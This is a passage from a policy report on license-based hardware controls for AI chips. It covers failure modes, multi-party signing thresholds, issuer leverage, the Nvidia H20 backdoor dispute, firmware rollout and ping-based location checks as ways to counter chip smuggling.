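O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could throttle a single capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them at once. When a chip runs a trained model to generate text for one user, it reads the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, but does little arithmetic with each weight. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, the chip has to perform about 3.4 trillion operations a second to keep up. Even if its arithmetic were limited to one percent of its peak speed, it could perform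 9.9 trillion. A limit on arithmetic alone would therefore hardly slow this use, so a scheme meant to prevent it has to limit memory transfers as well.

Petrie and colleagues suggest restricting what an unlicensed chip may do, instead of how fast it runs. Their FlexHEG device could revert to a "baseline ruleset", a simple set of permitted uses that nobody can take away. The ruleset might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, once the device confirms that the cluster has little bandwidth to the outside. It might also allow specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Most chips that serve finished models could then operate without a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models.

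This fallback would protect lawful owners better than a uniform slowdown, but it is much harder to build. An owner who prefers the baseline rules can stop renewing, so the issuer cannot force an update if someone finds a flaw in those rules. Petrie and Aarne consider this a major drawback. They also see no easy way to set the performance level of a permanent, throttled fallback, since a high level weakens enforcement and a low one is little better than a shutdown. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that baseline rules would be very hard to include in early devices, though designers could perhaps add them later.

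### Why failing open does not stop a smuggler

If a chip keeps running after its license runs out and only sends a report, its owner has to pass that report on. Petrie and colleagues observe that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches a device, and the owner also controls what leaves it. If the chip runs the same without a license, a smuggler can disconnect it and keep using it.

Web browsers have already tested this arrangement. A browser can ask the issuer of a website's certificate whether it has revoked the certificate early, but the issuer's server sometimes doesn't answer. If browsers blocked every site until they had an answer, one broken server could make thousands of sites unreachable, so most browsers loaded the site when no answer came.

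The check then failed in the cases it was meant for. An attacker who intercepts a victim's traffic to use a stolen certificate can usually also block the browser's request to the issuer. The browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate. Google removed most of these online checks from Chrome in 2012, partly for this reason, and began sending browsers a list of selected revoked certificates instead.

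A chip's owner always controls the chip's connection, whereas an attacker on the web has to get between the victim and the issuer. If the chip fails open, meaning it keeps running when it can't renew its license, it therefore can't enforce the license against an owner who is willing to block renewal, however secure the license check is.

Letting chips keep running when their reports stop is still reasonable where somebody can follow up. If a domestic cloud company's chips stop reporting, the regulator can telephone the company, send an inspector or go to court, because it knows where the data center is. Letting the chips run in the meantime does little harm, while stopping them could cut off thousands of customers because of a broken network connection.

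Failing open also suits schemes that only verify claims. Petrie and Aarne argue that if a device is used only for reporting, its owner can be allowed to choose whether to install rule updates, because each report identifies the rules it was made under. Another party can then reject a report made under outdated rules. The chip keeps working, but its owner loses whatever depended on the report, such as an approval or a partner's cooperation.

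### One lapse can stop a whole cluster

Large training jobs usually run in lockstep. Each chip completes its share of a step, then the chips exchange results. No chip can get far into the next step until the others catch up, so the whole job stops if a single chip does.

Suppose a job needs 10,000 chips running at once, and at each renewal every chip has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching expiry without a new license. If the failures are independent, the chance that all the chips renew successfully is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a failure rate of about one in a million. Even then, a job that goes through four renewals has a 4% chance of at least one interruption.

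Throttling a chip when its license expires, instead of stopping it, helps little if the chip is part of a job that runs across many chips. If one chip drops to 1% of its speed and the others wait for it, the whole job runs about a hundred times slower. This could be worse than a stoppage, because a slow chip may take longer to find than one that stops with an obvious error. A throttled chip should at least report to the owner's software why it has slowed down.

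The 37% figure holds only if the failures are independent. If the same one-in-10,000 risk comes entirely from the site's network connection, all the chips fail together or none do, and the job survives 99.99% of renewals. Isolated and shared failures therefore need different protection.

Spare chips work well against isolated failures. In the example, an average of one chip lapses at each renewal. Two spares raise the chance of having enough working chips from 37% to 92%, and four raise it to 99.6%. Data centers often replace a whole server at a time. An H100 server typically holds eight chips, so four spare servers would add 32 chips, or 0.3% of the cluster. Spares don't help when the issuer is unreachable, because their licenses run out too.

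A spare also needs a license when the job needs the chip. In the firmware design, the meter counts idle clock cycles, so an idle spare uses up its allowance while it is switched on. Leaving the spare off with an unused license in its memory avoids this. In the fresh-request design, a spare that has been off has no allowance and must contact the issuer before it can take over.

Checkpoints limit the damage from both kinds of failure. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and the state of its training, from which the job can resume. If a job saves one every hour, an unexpected stop loses half an hour of work on average. If restarting takes another 15 minutes, a job on 10,000 chips loses about 7,500 chip-hours in total.

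An ordinary expiry should lose much less work, because the meter makes it predictable. If the owner's software can read the meter, it can save a checkpoint just before the first chip in the cluster runs out. An unexpected lapse is harder to handle, but a design that blocked arithmetic and still allowed a chip to copy out its memory contents would save the latest work. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 paper might prevent that copying, since some of them would control the switches that move data around the chip.

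Staggered expiry spreads the issuer's workload and lets the owner notice a problem from the first few lapses. But for a job that needs every chip, it can make a failure that affects all the chips worse. If 10,000 weekly licenses expire at evenly spaced times and the chips hold no reserve, about one expires every minute, so the job would stop within about a minute of losing contact with the issuer. If the licenses all expired together, the job could continue for three and a half days on average.

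Staggering the renewal requests is better. Chips in the same job can have licenses that expire together, while the owner's software fetches the replacements at different times over the preceding days. Different jobs can have different expiry dates, so one missed renewal does not stop the entire data center.

An issuer also has to show that failures are as rare as it hopes. If 100,000 chips renew every week, 30 weeks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million renewals fail, assuming failures are independent. Failing open suits such a trial because the chips can keep working and record each time they would have stopped.

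### How lawful owners could lose their licenses

The most obvious cause is a broken network connection. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes both licenses that last for days and emergency channels, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying storage devices. A courier could bring stored licenses even to a site that had lost power. But in the fresh-request design, the chips have to stay on while the courier travels to the issuer and back, because a power cut erases the requests that the new licenses answer. Storms and earthquakes can cut power and communications together, so a site with this design needs backup power that lasts at least as long as the journey.

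The issuer may also be overloaded or under attack. A company's rivals or a hostile state could stop the company's chips by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic. Stored licenses offer good protection because the issuer can sign them early and place copies on many servers, which don't need the private key. Petrie suggested in 2024 that chip manufacturers distribute approved licenses from the servers they already run.

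The issuer must sign a fresh license while the chip waits, so it needs several signing sites that can take over from one another. If renewal also depends on a location check, an attack on the servers that measure the chip's distance could block renewal. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many such servers, each strongly protected.

Requiring more signatures also makes renewal less reliable. Suppose three bodies sign licenses, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If the chip needs all three signatures, renewal will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. If any two are enough, it will be unavailable for less than two minutes a year, provided the outages are independent. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for schemes in which several parties approve training runs.

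FlexHEG's expiring rules create a similar problem, because a failed negotiation over the next version could lock every device. *International Security Applications* proposes letting some of the approvers extend the current version if the full group cannot agree on a new one. This would keep devices running through a deadlock, but one side might secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers after agreeing to stricter ones.

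Losing the signing key would be far more serious than an outage. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, chips would be permanently disabled once they had used the licenses already issued. The paper recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, using hardware security modules, and strictly controlling physical access. Extra copies make the key harder to lose but easier to steal.

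The firmware design could recover through an update with a new public key, as long as the manufacturer's own signing key survived. Security blocks can't accept a new key, but designers could build in a second public key from the start and keep the matching private key offline for emergencies. They would have to include the second public key in every block, because a single block without it would keep the chip locked.

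The license circuits can also fail. Petrie relies on ordinary chip testing, which should catch most blocks that are faulty when they leave the factory but can't rule out false alarms during use. An interference detector that resets a block's allowance to zero could go off by mistake. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would contain 100 million of these detectors. Even if each gave a false alarm only once in a billion days, the cluster would lose a chip about every ten days.

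A false alarm is temporary because a new license restores the block, but a chip with a permanently faulty block has to be replaced. Letting chips run with a few failed blocks would avoid some of these losses, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to overcome.

An intruder in a data center's management software could stop the chips without touching the license system. A chip loses its current allowance when it restarts, so a command to restart every machine would leave a fresh-request cluster with no allowance. Petrie lists blocking legitimate use among the threats that security blocks must resist, but the blocks cannot prevent a restart, so the data center itself has to protect the software that can order one.

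### Outages caused by forgotten dates

Some large outages began with an overlooked expiry date. On December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services, according to the regulator Ofcom. The failure also affected customers of other companies that used O2's network. O2's supplier, Ericsson, traced it to an expired certificate in software that helped connect phones to data services.

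Daffron and Quantrill (2018), in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage*, report that the outage affected 25 million O2 customers and lasted nearly 24 hours. TechRadar's *O2 network outage over as UK 4G restored* reported that 3G returned late that night and 4G early the next morning. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the outage also affected London's transport timetable service and some National Health Service trusts.

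The same software failed elsewhere at the same time, affecting an estimated 11 countries in total (Tech Monitor, 2018). In Japan, SoftBank's network also went down, but Mobile Europe reported that the company rebooted it after four hours. Separate companies on different continents failed together because their software contained the same expired certificate. A date built into license-checking firmware could likewise make every chip of one model fail at once.

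VMware, whose software divides one server into several virtual machines, accidentally left a test version's license time limit in a released product. On August 12, 2008, servers with that version began failing to start virtual machines, even for customers with valid licenses. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, which spared many customers an immediate shutdown, and VMware released a fix within about a day.

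Mozilla had a similar failure in May 2019, when a certificate used to approve add-ons for its Firefox browser expired. The add-ons were fine, but Firefox could no longer confirm their signatures and disabled most of them. Each copy of the browser repeated the check about once a day, at different times, so the failure spread gradually and Mozilla had time to postpone the check for users whose add-ons still worked. It released a first fix in less than 12 hours.

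Mozilla's failure points to a risk that a reserve of licenses wouldn't protect against. A chip could hold a month of valid licenses and still reject all of them if a certificate needed to verify them had expired. Petrie's designs avoid this by giving the chip a plain public key with no expiry date. If an issuer wants its signing keys to expire, the new key has to reach every chip long before the old one stops working.

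Recovery was possible in all these cases because engineers could still change the affected software. A chip that fails closed should likewise accept firmware updates and licenses while it is locked, because otherwise the chips that need a fix couldn't receive it.

### Slowing down before stopping

For chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, a period of reduced speed before a full stop seems a reasonable compromise. A chip with weekly licenses and one in reserve can run for at most 14 days after a refusal. Three more days at half speed would add the equivalent of 1.5 days of full use, or about 11%. On 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that extra use comes to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one-twentieth of the EU threshold.

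The slowdown would be easy to notice, and a lawful owner would have three more days to find the fault. After that, the chip would stop computing but still accept a license and, if the design allowed it, let the owner copy out saved work. It should not keep running at 1% indefinitely, because that would still be worthwhile for someone with enough smuggled chips.

Trusted domestic operators need a less severe response to a missed renewal. Their chips could continue at full speed and report it, stopping only after the regulator has had time to investigate. Under an agreement between rivals, even a few days at half speed could matter, since a million H100s running at half speed can perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 14 hours. Chips covered by such an agreement should stop as soon as their allowance ends. Hospitals and other essential services would then need a fallback that permits only approved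 models, which early devices may not support.

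## Deciding who can refuse a license

The body that signs license renewals can stop another party's chips by not signing, since the chips stop once their remaining licenses run out. It doesn't have to enter the data center, break into a network or seize equipment.

Threatening to refuse a license may be more useful to the issuer than refusing it. A country that depends on AI chips for medical imaging, banking or military planning might concede a lot to keep them running. Because a refusal is easy to reverse, an issuer could let the licenses lapse for a day as a warning, which would make its next threat more believable.

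### Rules, leverage and stolen keys

An issuer enforces agreed rules when it refuses a license because the owner broke a condition both sides had accepted, such as keeping the chips in an approved country. It uses the license as leverage when it refuses, or threatens to refuse, to get something else, such as a trade concession or a higher price. In both cases the chip stops because it has no valid license, so better hardware can't separate enforcement from leverage. An issuer can also disguise leverage by punishing a trivial breach or blaming a delay on maintenance.

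Fear of retaliation would restrain states that sign each other's licenses, because each can answer a refusal with one of its own. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a case where this restraint fails. A state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else, stopping its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

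A thief who copies the issuer's private key can sign unlimited licenses but can't stop anyone's chips, because the issuer can still sign licenses too. To stop them, the thief would have to destroy every copy of the key or take control of the issuer's systems.

A theft may also go unnoticed, because a forged license passes every check. In a stored-license design, the issuer could look for attestation reports showing a license number it never issued. This would catch only chips whose owners still send reports, and a smuggler has no reason to send them.

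### Possible issuers

| Issuer | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Already runs servers that can reach customers | Has a commercial interest in each decision |
| National regulator | Answers to its own courts and legislature | Has power over foreign owners who can't hold it to account |
| International body | No single government decides | May be slow or deadlocked |
| Several bodies together | One stolen key need not be enough to forge a license | One refusal may be enough to block a license |

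Petrie's 2024 paper leaves open who should decide but argues that chipmakers probably should not, because they have a conflict of interest. Denying a license could bring bad publicity and lose a customer, so a chipmaker would probably renew too readily. A chipmaker could also refuse renewals to make customers replace old chips.

Petrie would limit chipmakers to distributing licenses that the regulator has already signed, so that they couldn't approve one by accident.

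In the firmware design, the chipmaker could still sign new firmware that rejects every license. A government that can give the chipmaker orders could therefore interfere indirectly, even if an international body signs the licenses. Security blocks reduce this risk because their public key is fixed.

If a national regulator issues the licenses, the main question is which country it should belong to. Aarne and Petrie warn that licenses from the government of the country where the chip is meant to run would give that government much more power over individual users. Such licenses would also do little for an exporting country that suspects the host government of helping to divert chips. If the exporting country issues the licenses instead, it can stop diversion, but every foreign owner then depends on its goodwill. Ansari lists such sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI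 through computing power.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argue in the FlexHEG *Interim Report* that hardware controls would not give governments a fundamentally new kind of power, because a determined government could already restrict sales of powerful chips to approved cloud companies and make those companies monitor and control their customers. The argument is fairly convincing within one country but less so across borders, where a government normally needs local cooperation to shut down a data center.

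Aarne and Petrie also describe a weaker power, a region lock, which stops a chip from working if it can't prove it is close enough to an approved server. The server's owner decides where chips may run but can't single out one company's chips within an approved region. This greatly limits the owner's ability to apply targeted pressure, though the owner could still cut off a whole region.

### How many signatures a license needs

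Several bodies can share the power to sign licenses. Suppose there are *n* signatories and a chip accepts a license only if at least *k* of them have signed it. A thief then needs *k* keys to forge a license. Blocking a license takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because that leaves only *k* − 1 signatories willing to sign. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few because it leaves *k* willing signatories.

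Petrie suggests requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign a license. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so a thief would need six keys to forge a license, and any four regulators could block one by refusing.

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of signatories, each extra key a thief must steal means one fewer refusal is needed to block a license. The table below illustrates this tradeoff, assuming that each signatory has a 1% chance a year of losing its key to a thief and a 5% chance of refusing for political reasons. It also assumes these events are independent and treats events in the same year as simultaneous.

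| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Chance of forgery in a year | Chance of a block in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three signatures makes forgery extremely unlikely, but it leaves about a one-in-seven chance each year that somebody blocks renewals. Requiring only one almost eliminates blocking, but one stolen signing key is then enough to forge licenses. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise, and three of five is better on both measures.

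Adding signatories helps only if they act independently. If three of the five belong to one alliance, that alliance can approve or block any license by itself. A spy agency that can steal one key may also be able to steal several, especially if the signatories all use the same security equipment.

The signatories are a special case because each already has a key. Under a one-of-three rule, any signatory can license its own chips without the others' approval, so the rule does not constrain the signatories. Under a two-of-three rule, a dishonest signatory needs one accomplice or one stolen key. Under a three-of-three rule, it needs both of the other keys, but it can also stop the other signatories' chips by refusing to sign their licenses.

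Shared signing also depends on the license check working as described. Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs design each other's security hardware, but reject this for the guarantee processor, which checks the licenses in FlexHEG. A bloc could plant a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips regardless of the signing rules.

Another proposal is to give each device two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This guards against a hidden flaw in either processor, but it lets either processor stop the device, just as either signer can block approval under a two-of-two signing rule.

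### FlexHEG's different rules for different decisions

Aarne and Petrie's basic plan requires every approver to sign any change to FlexHEG's rules. The approvers would be a small set of major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a seat. Unanimity makes it hard for any group to turn the rules against one member. But the approver most willing to accept risk can block a new safety rule, and each added approver slows agreement.

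The alternative is a majority or supermajority vote, possibly with more votes for some states. A large enough group could then outvote a major power. For example, it could slow down a type of chip used mainly in that country, perhaps to force the country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto.

FlexHEG's rules expire, so a majority of approvers could extend the current ones if they can't all agree on a replacement. Operating licenses for individual devices could require a signature from only one of the major states. With three approvers, any one could block a replacement, but it would take two to block an extension and all three to deny a device its license.

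| Decision | Signatures required | What one state can do alone | What two states can do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | 3 of 3 | Block the change | Block the change |
| Extend the current rules | 2 of 3 | Neither extend them nor let them expire | Extend them or let them expire |
| License one device | 1 of 3 | License any device | License any device |

A single state could hold up new rules but couldn't shut down anybody's devices. Two states could press the third by threatening to let the current rules expire, but carrying out the threat would lock their own devices too, because the same rules apply to every device. If they instead refused to license particular devices, their own would keep running, which makes device licenses the more dangerous tool for coercion. Accepting any one state's signature on a device license reduces that danger, since all three would have to refuse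 before a device stopped.

The arrangement for device licenses suits efforts to stop smugglers or terrorists whom all the major states oppose, but it would not enforce a limit on the states themselves.

Some designers might want the coercive power. Aarne and Petrie discuss giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. A state that was falling behind could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. But the leaders would have to agree to the arrangement in advance, when they had the most to lose.

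An agreement can also do without any power to stop chips. Each side would use the hardware to prove that it was following the rules, and would leave the agreement if the other side broke them. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable, and use a simple model to explain why. Call the value of keeping the agreement 1, the value of winning an AI race *v*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe *c*, and the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins *p*. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement is then a bad bet if

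*v* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the first side to break the agreement would need a better than 74% chance of winning to benefit. Locks would raise that side's chance of winning, because a rival whose chips remained locked would struggle to catch up, while one without locks could respond at once. The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions, and falls to 56% if winning is worth 2.

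### Limiting the issuer's discretion

Four other safeguards would restrict what an issuer can do, and each makes enforcement weaker or slower.

| Safeguard | How it protects owners | What enforcement gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses in escrow | A third party can keep delivering licenses during a dispute | The ability to stop chips quickly |
| Renewal by default | The issuer has to identify a breach before refusing | Refusal on suspicion, and general pauses |
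| Appeal | Another body can overturn a refusal | Time, if chips keep running during the appeal |
| Published refusals | Other owners and governments can see how the issuer uses its power | Secrecy during investigations |

With escrow, the issuer signs licenses in advance and gives them to a custodian, who releases them on a schedule. If the custodian holds 26 weekly licenses for each chip and must release them whatever happens, the issuer can't stop the chips for about six months. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed could perform 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, six times the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk. Letting the custodian withhold licenses after a breach makes enforcement faster, but it means the custodian can also refuse licenses.

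Stealing licenses from escrow does less damage than stealing a signing key, because each license works on only one chip. But escrow requires licenses that can be signed in advance and stored. If each license had to be signed in response to a fresh request from the chip, the custodian would need its own signing key.

Renewal by default puts the burden of proof on the issuer. Software must sign every request unless someone has recorded a specific breach. Suppose an investigation takes 60 days and the chips have up to 14 days of licenses left when it ends. A guilty owner with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the chips stopped.

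This rule also prevents a general pause, because most of the affected owners would have done nothing wrong. An emergency exception with its own signing threshold could allow one, but it would need safeguards too. If the issuer controls the server, default renewal is only a promise, because the issuer can always switch it off.

Appeals have a similar weakness if a tribunal can only order the issuer to sign a license, because the issuer can ignore the order. The tribunal could have its own signing key, but that would give thieves another key to steal.

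The rules also have to specify whether chips keep running during an appeal. One sensible test is whether the owner can show where the chips are. A company with its chips in a known data center could keep its licenses while it appealed, but an owner who couldn't show where its chips were would lose its licenses at once.

Publishing refusals would expose an issuer that favoured its own country's companies or punished political opponents. The public log should also record requests that go unanswered after a fixed time, since an issuer could otherwise delay instead of refusing. The log would not reveal cases where an issuer threatened to refuse a license and the chip owner gave in, because the license would then be granted.

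Publication is also useful in an agreement between states. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could pretend to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. If other states could verify that nobody was licensing the missing chips, a government that had really lost them could regain some trust.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Suspicion of remote control has already caused trouble for chips with no licensing scheme. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was worried that others could track the chips and turn them off remotely. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier.

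The regulator, quoted by TRT World (2025), noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. That is hard to reconcile with Ansari's review, which places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

China told Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

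Nvidia went further the next week. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company post by David Reber Jr., argued that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. The post appeared in English and Chinese and also urged American policymakers to drop such proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Reber makes three main objections, and they apply to chip licensing to different degrees:

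- **Secret access.** Reber objects to controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. An openly documented license is different, because the owner knows when it expires and requests the next one. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes licensing as a predictable form of control for this reason.
- **A single point of failure.** Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government access through a store of keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. A license issuer's key can't decrypt anybody's data, but stealing it could still undermine every chip that trusts it. Shared signing reduces that risk, at the price of more vetoes.
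- **Control by someone else.** Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This is the strongest objection, because openness does not answer it. An owner can understand a license perfectly and still depend on the issuer to renew it.

Nvidia has since become more willing to help with tracking. In November 2026, US congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately called the location checks in a proposed chip-security law feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require licenses to operate advanced chips.

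On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

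Tracking does not stop a chip, so the new requirement is compatible with Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches.

Ukraine, like China, worries about foreign control of technology it depends on. Newsroom America also mentions a dispute over Starshield, a satellite network that SpaceX provides to Ukraine. Ukraine's president said restrictions on the network were hampering the country's drone defences, while SpaceX denied slowing it down.

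### Licensing as a replacement for export bans

Supporters of licensing reply that buyers may otherwise get no chips at all. CNAS argues that American export controls are broad because officials can't reliably tell who holds a chip after export. The controls also have to keep expanding, because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous model. If an exporter could cut off a chip after a violation, it could risk selling to more customers. CNAS proposes that the US government define security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions.

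Some buyers would probably accept such a trade. Martin quotes a sales executive at a computer supplier with a business in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool, if it helped customers get approval for chips. But monitoring is a much milder condition than an expiring license.

Governments have more reason to hesitate. An export ban blocks future purchases, while a license refusal can stop chips that hospitals and companies already rely on. The more licensed chips a country installs, the more it depends on the issuer and the more leverage the issuer has. CNAS worries that blanket bans encourage foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains. Giving the US the power to switch off chips could have the same effect, and the H20 dispute suggests that even a rumour of such a power can damage trust.

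Shared signing could make the trade more acceptable, but two governments aren't enough. If either the exporting or the importing government can approve a license, the importer can keep diverted chips running. If both must approve it, the exporter can use refusal as leverage. If any two of three signatories could approve a license, the exporter could stop the importer's chips only if the third signatory also refused. Washington and Beijing would struggle to find a third party they both trusted, and the arrangement would fail if either could secretly control that party.

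## Putting licensing on new and already sold chips

A manufacturer can add licensing through new firmware or new circuits. Petrie's 2024 design uses firmware, so it can be added to chips that customers already own. The 2025 design requires thousands of security blocks in the chip's circuits, so it works only on chips that have not yet been made.

Firmware can also add licensing to chips of an existing design that have not left the factory. The manufacturer can install the licensing firmware before the sale and raise the chip's minimum firmware version so that older firmware won't start. Because the buyer has no chance to refuse the update, the firmware is much more useful on these chips than on identical ones already in data centers.

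| Chips | How licensing gets onto them | Who can avoid it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already sold | The owner installs an update | Any owner who declines | The owner's cooperation, and spare fuse bits |
| New, existing design | The manufacturer installs firmware before the sale | Someone who defeats the firmware check | Spare fuse bits, and software flaws that every chip shares |
| New design | Engineers build in the circuits | Someone who defeats the circuits | Development time, and design errors that no update can fix |

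### How long development would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could have a robust firmware version ready in six months and deploy it within a year. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. The estimates differ partly because Petrie would reuse security features that many chips already have, while CNAS wanted a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip.

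CNAS published its report in January 2024, so its estimated range runs from July 2025 to January 2028. The year Petrie estimated has already passed. But both are estimates of engineering time, and the engineering can't start until a manufacturer decides to do it.

Ansari's 2026 readiness ratings are more cautious. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and places enforcement built into hardware, such as an off-switch, among the least mature mechanisms. The ratings reflect what engineers have demonstrated, so they don't prove the six-month estimate wrong, but it does look optimistic. The amount of spare one-way memory and the right way to protect the halt both depend on details that only the manufacturer knows.

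The longer licensing is delayed, the more chips are sold without it. The table assumes that the computing power sold doubles every year, so the total ever sold doubles too. It ignores chips that wear out and assumes that no owner updates an old chip.

| Wait until all new chips have licensing | Unlicensed computing power by then (today = 1) | Years from today until it is 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
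| 1 year | 2 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 years | 16 | 7.3 |

A four-year wait leaves eight times as much unlicensed computing power as a one-year wait. Later sales reduce its share of the total, but the amount stays the same until the chips fail or their owners retire them. This is a strong reason to ship imperfect firmware early, while engineers work on better circuits.

### Chips that never take the update

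The chips an enforcer most wants to control are the least likely to receive the update. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Their holders have no reason to install firmware that requires a license they can't get. If all 450,000 were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six and a half days.

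Lawful owners also have reasons to refuse the update. It adds a way for their chips to stop working and gives them nothing in return. It could also lower a chip's resale value, since some buyers would pay more for one that runs without a license. Raising the minimum firmware version is permanent, so an owner can't undo the update before selling the chip.

Advocates have suggested three inducements:

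- **Warranty.** The manufacturer could refuse to repair or replace chips that lack the update. This matters to a company with thousands of chips under warranty, but it loses its force as the warranties expire.
- **Access to future purchases.** The manufacturer could sell its next generation only to customers who have updated their existing chips. A cloud company that wants 50,000 new chips would probably update 10,000 old ones to get them. A buyer who goes through a chain of resellers is harder to hold to the bargain.
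- **Easier export terms.** A government could approve sales more readily for companies, or whole countries, whose chips use licensing. This is the largest reward, but the manufacturer can't offer it alone.

Access to future purchases is probably the best of the three for big cloud companies, because they need new chips regularly and would fall behind their competitors if refused. All three depend on the owner wanting to keep a good relationship with the manufacturer or the exporting government. They also depend on proof that the owner has installed the update, which some older boards can't provide.

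An update that reached only some chips would still help investigators. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 50,000. If 900,000 lawful chips install the update and prove it, 100,000 remain, half of them diverted. An inspector who picks one of the remaining chips at random to trace has a 50% chance of finding smuggling, compared with 5% before the update. The inspector would need records of who bought each chip, because a chip that never reports provides no information about who has it.

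### Proving where a chip is

Governments and manufacturers have so far put more effort into finding chips than into stopping them from working. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, assessed the main methods of finding chips. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that they compared five: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a kind of geolocation, met all four criteria.

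In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres from the server. A slow connection makes the chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. The chip has to sign its reply with a private key that nobody can extract, or another machine near the server could reply in its place.

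The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. This ranking is robust, but it comes from a model. The team warns that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". The team recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

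Authorities can learn from a missed location check that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps working until somebody finds it. A license can stop a chip but can't reveal that someone has moved it. If each license renewal required a location check, a missed check would alert the authorities and also stop the chip when its current license expired.

Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software for checking where chips are located. Customers can use it in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and Nvidia says it will also keep checking their sites after shipment. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention disabling a chip that fails a check.

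The software covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. The new requirement should raise that share considerably, but Nvidia cannot instruct companies that receive chips through smugglers.

### The industry's feasibility objection

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. The association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

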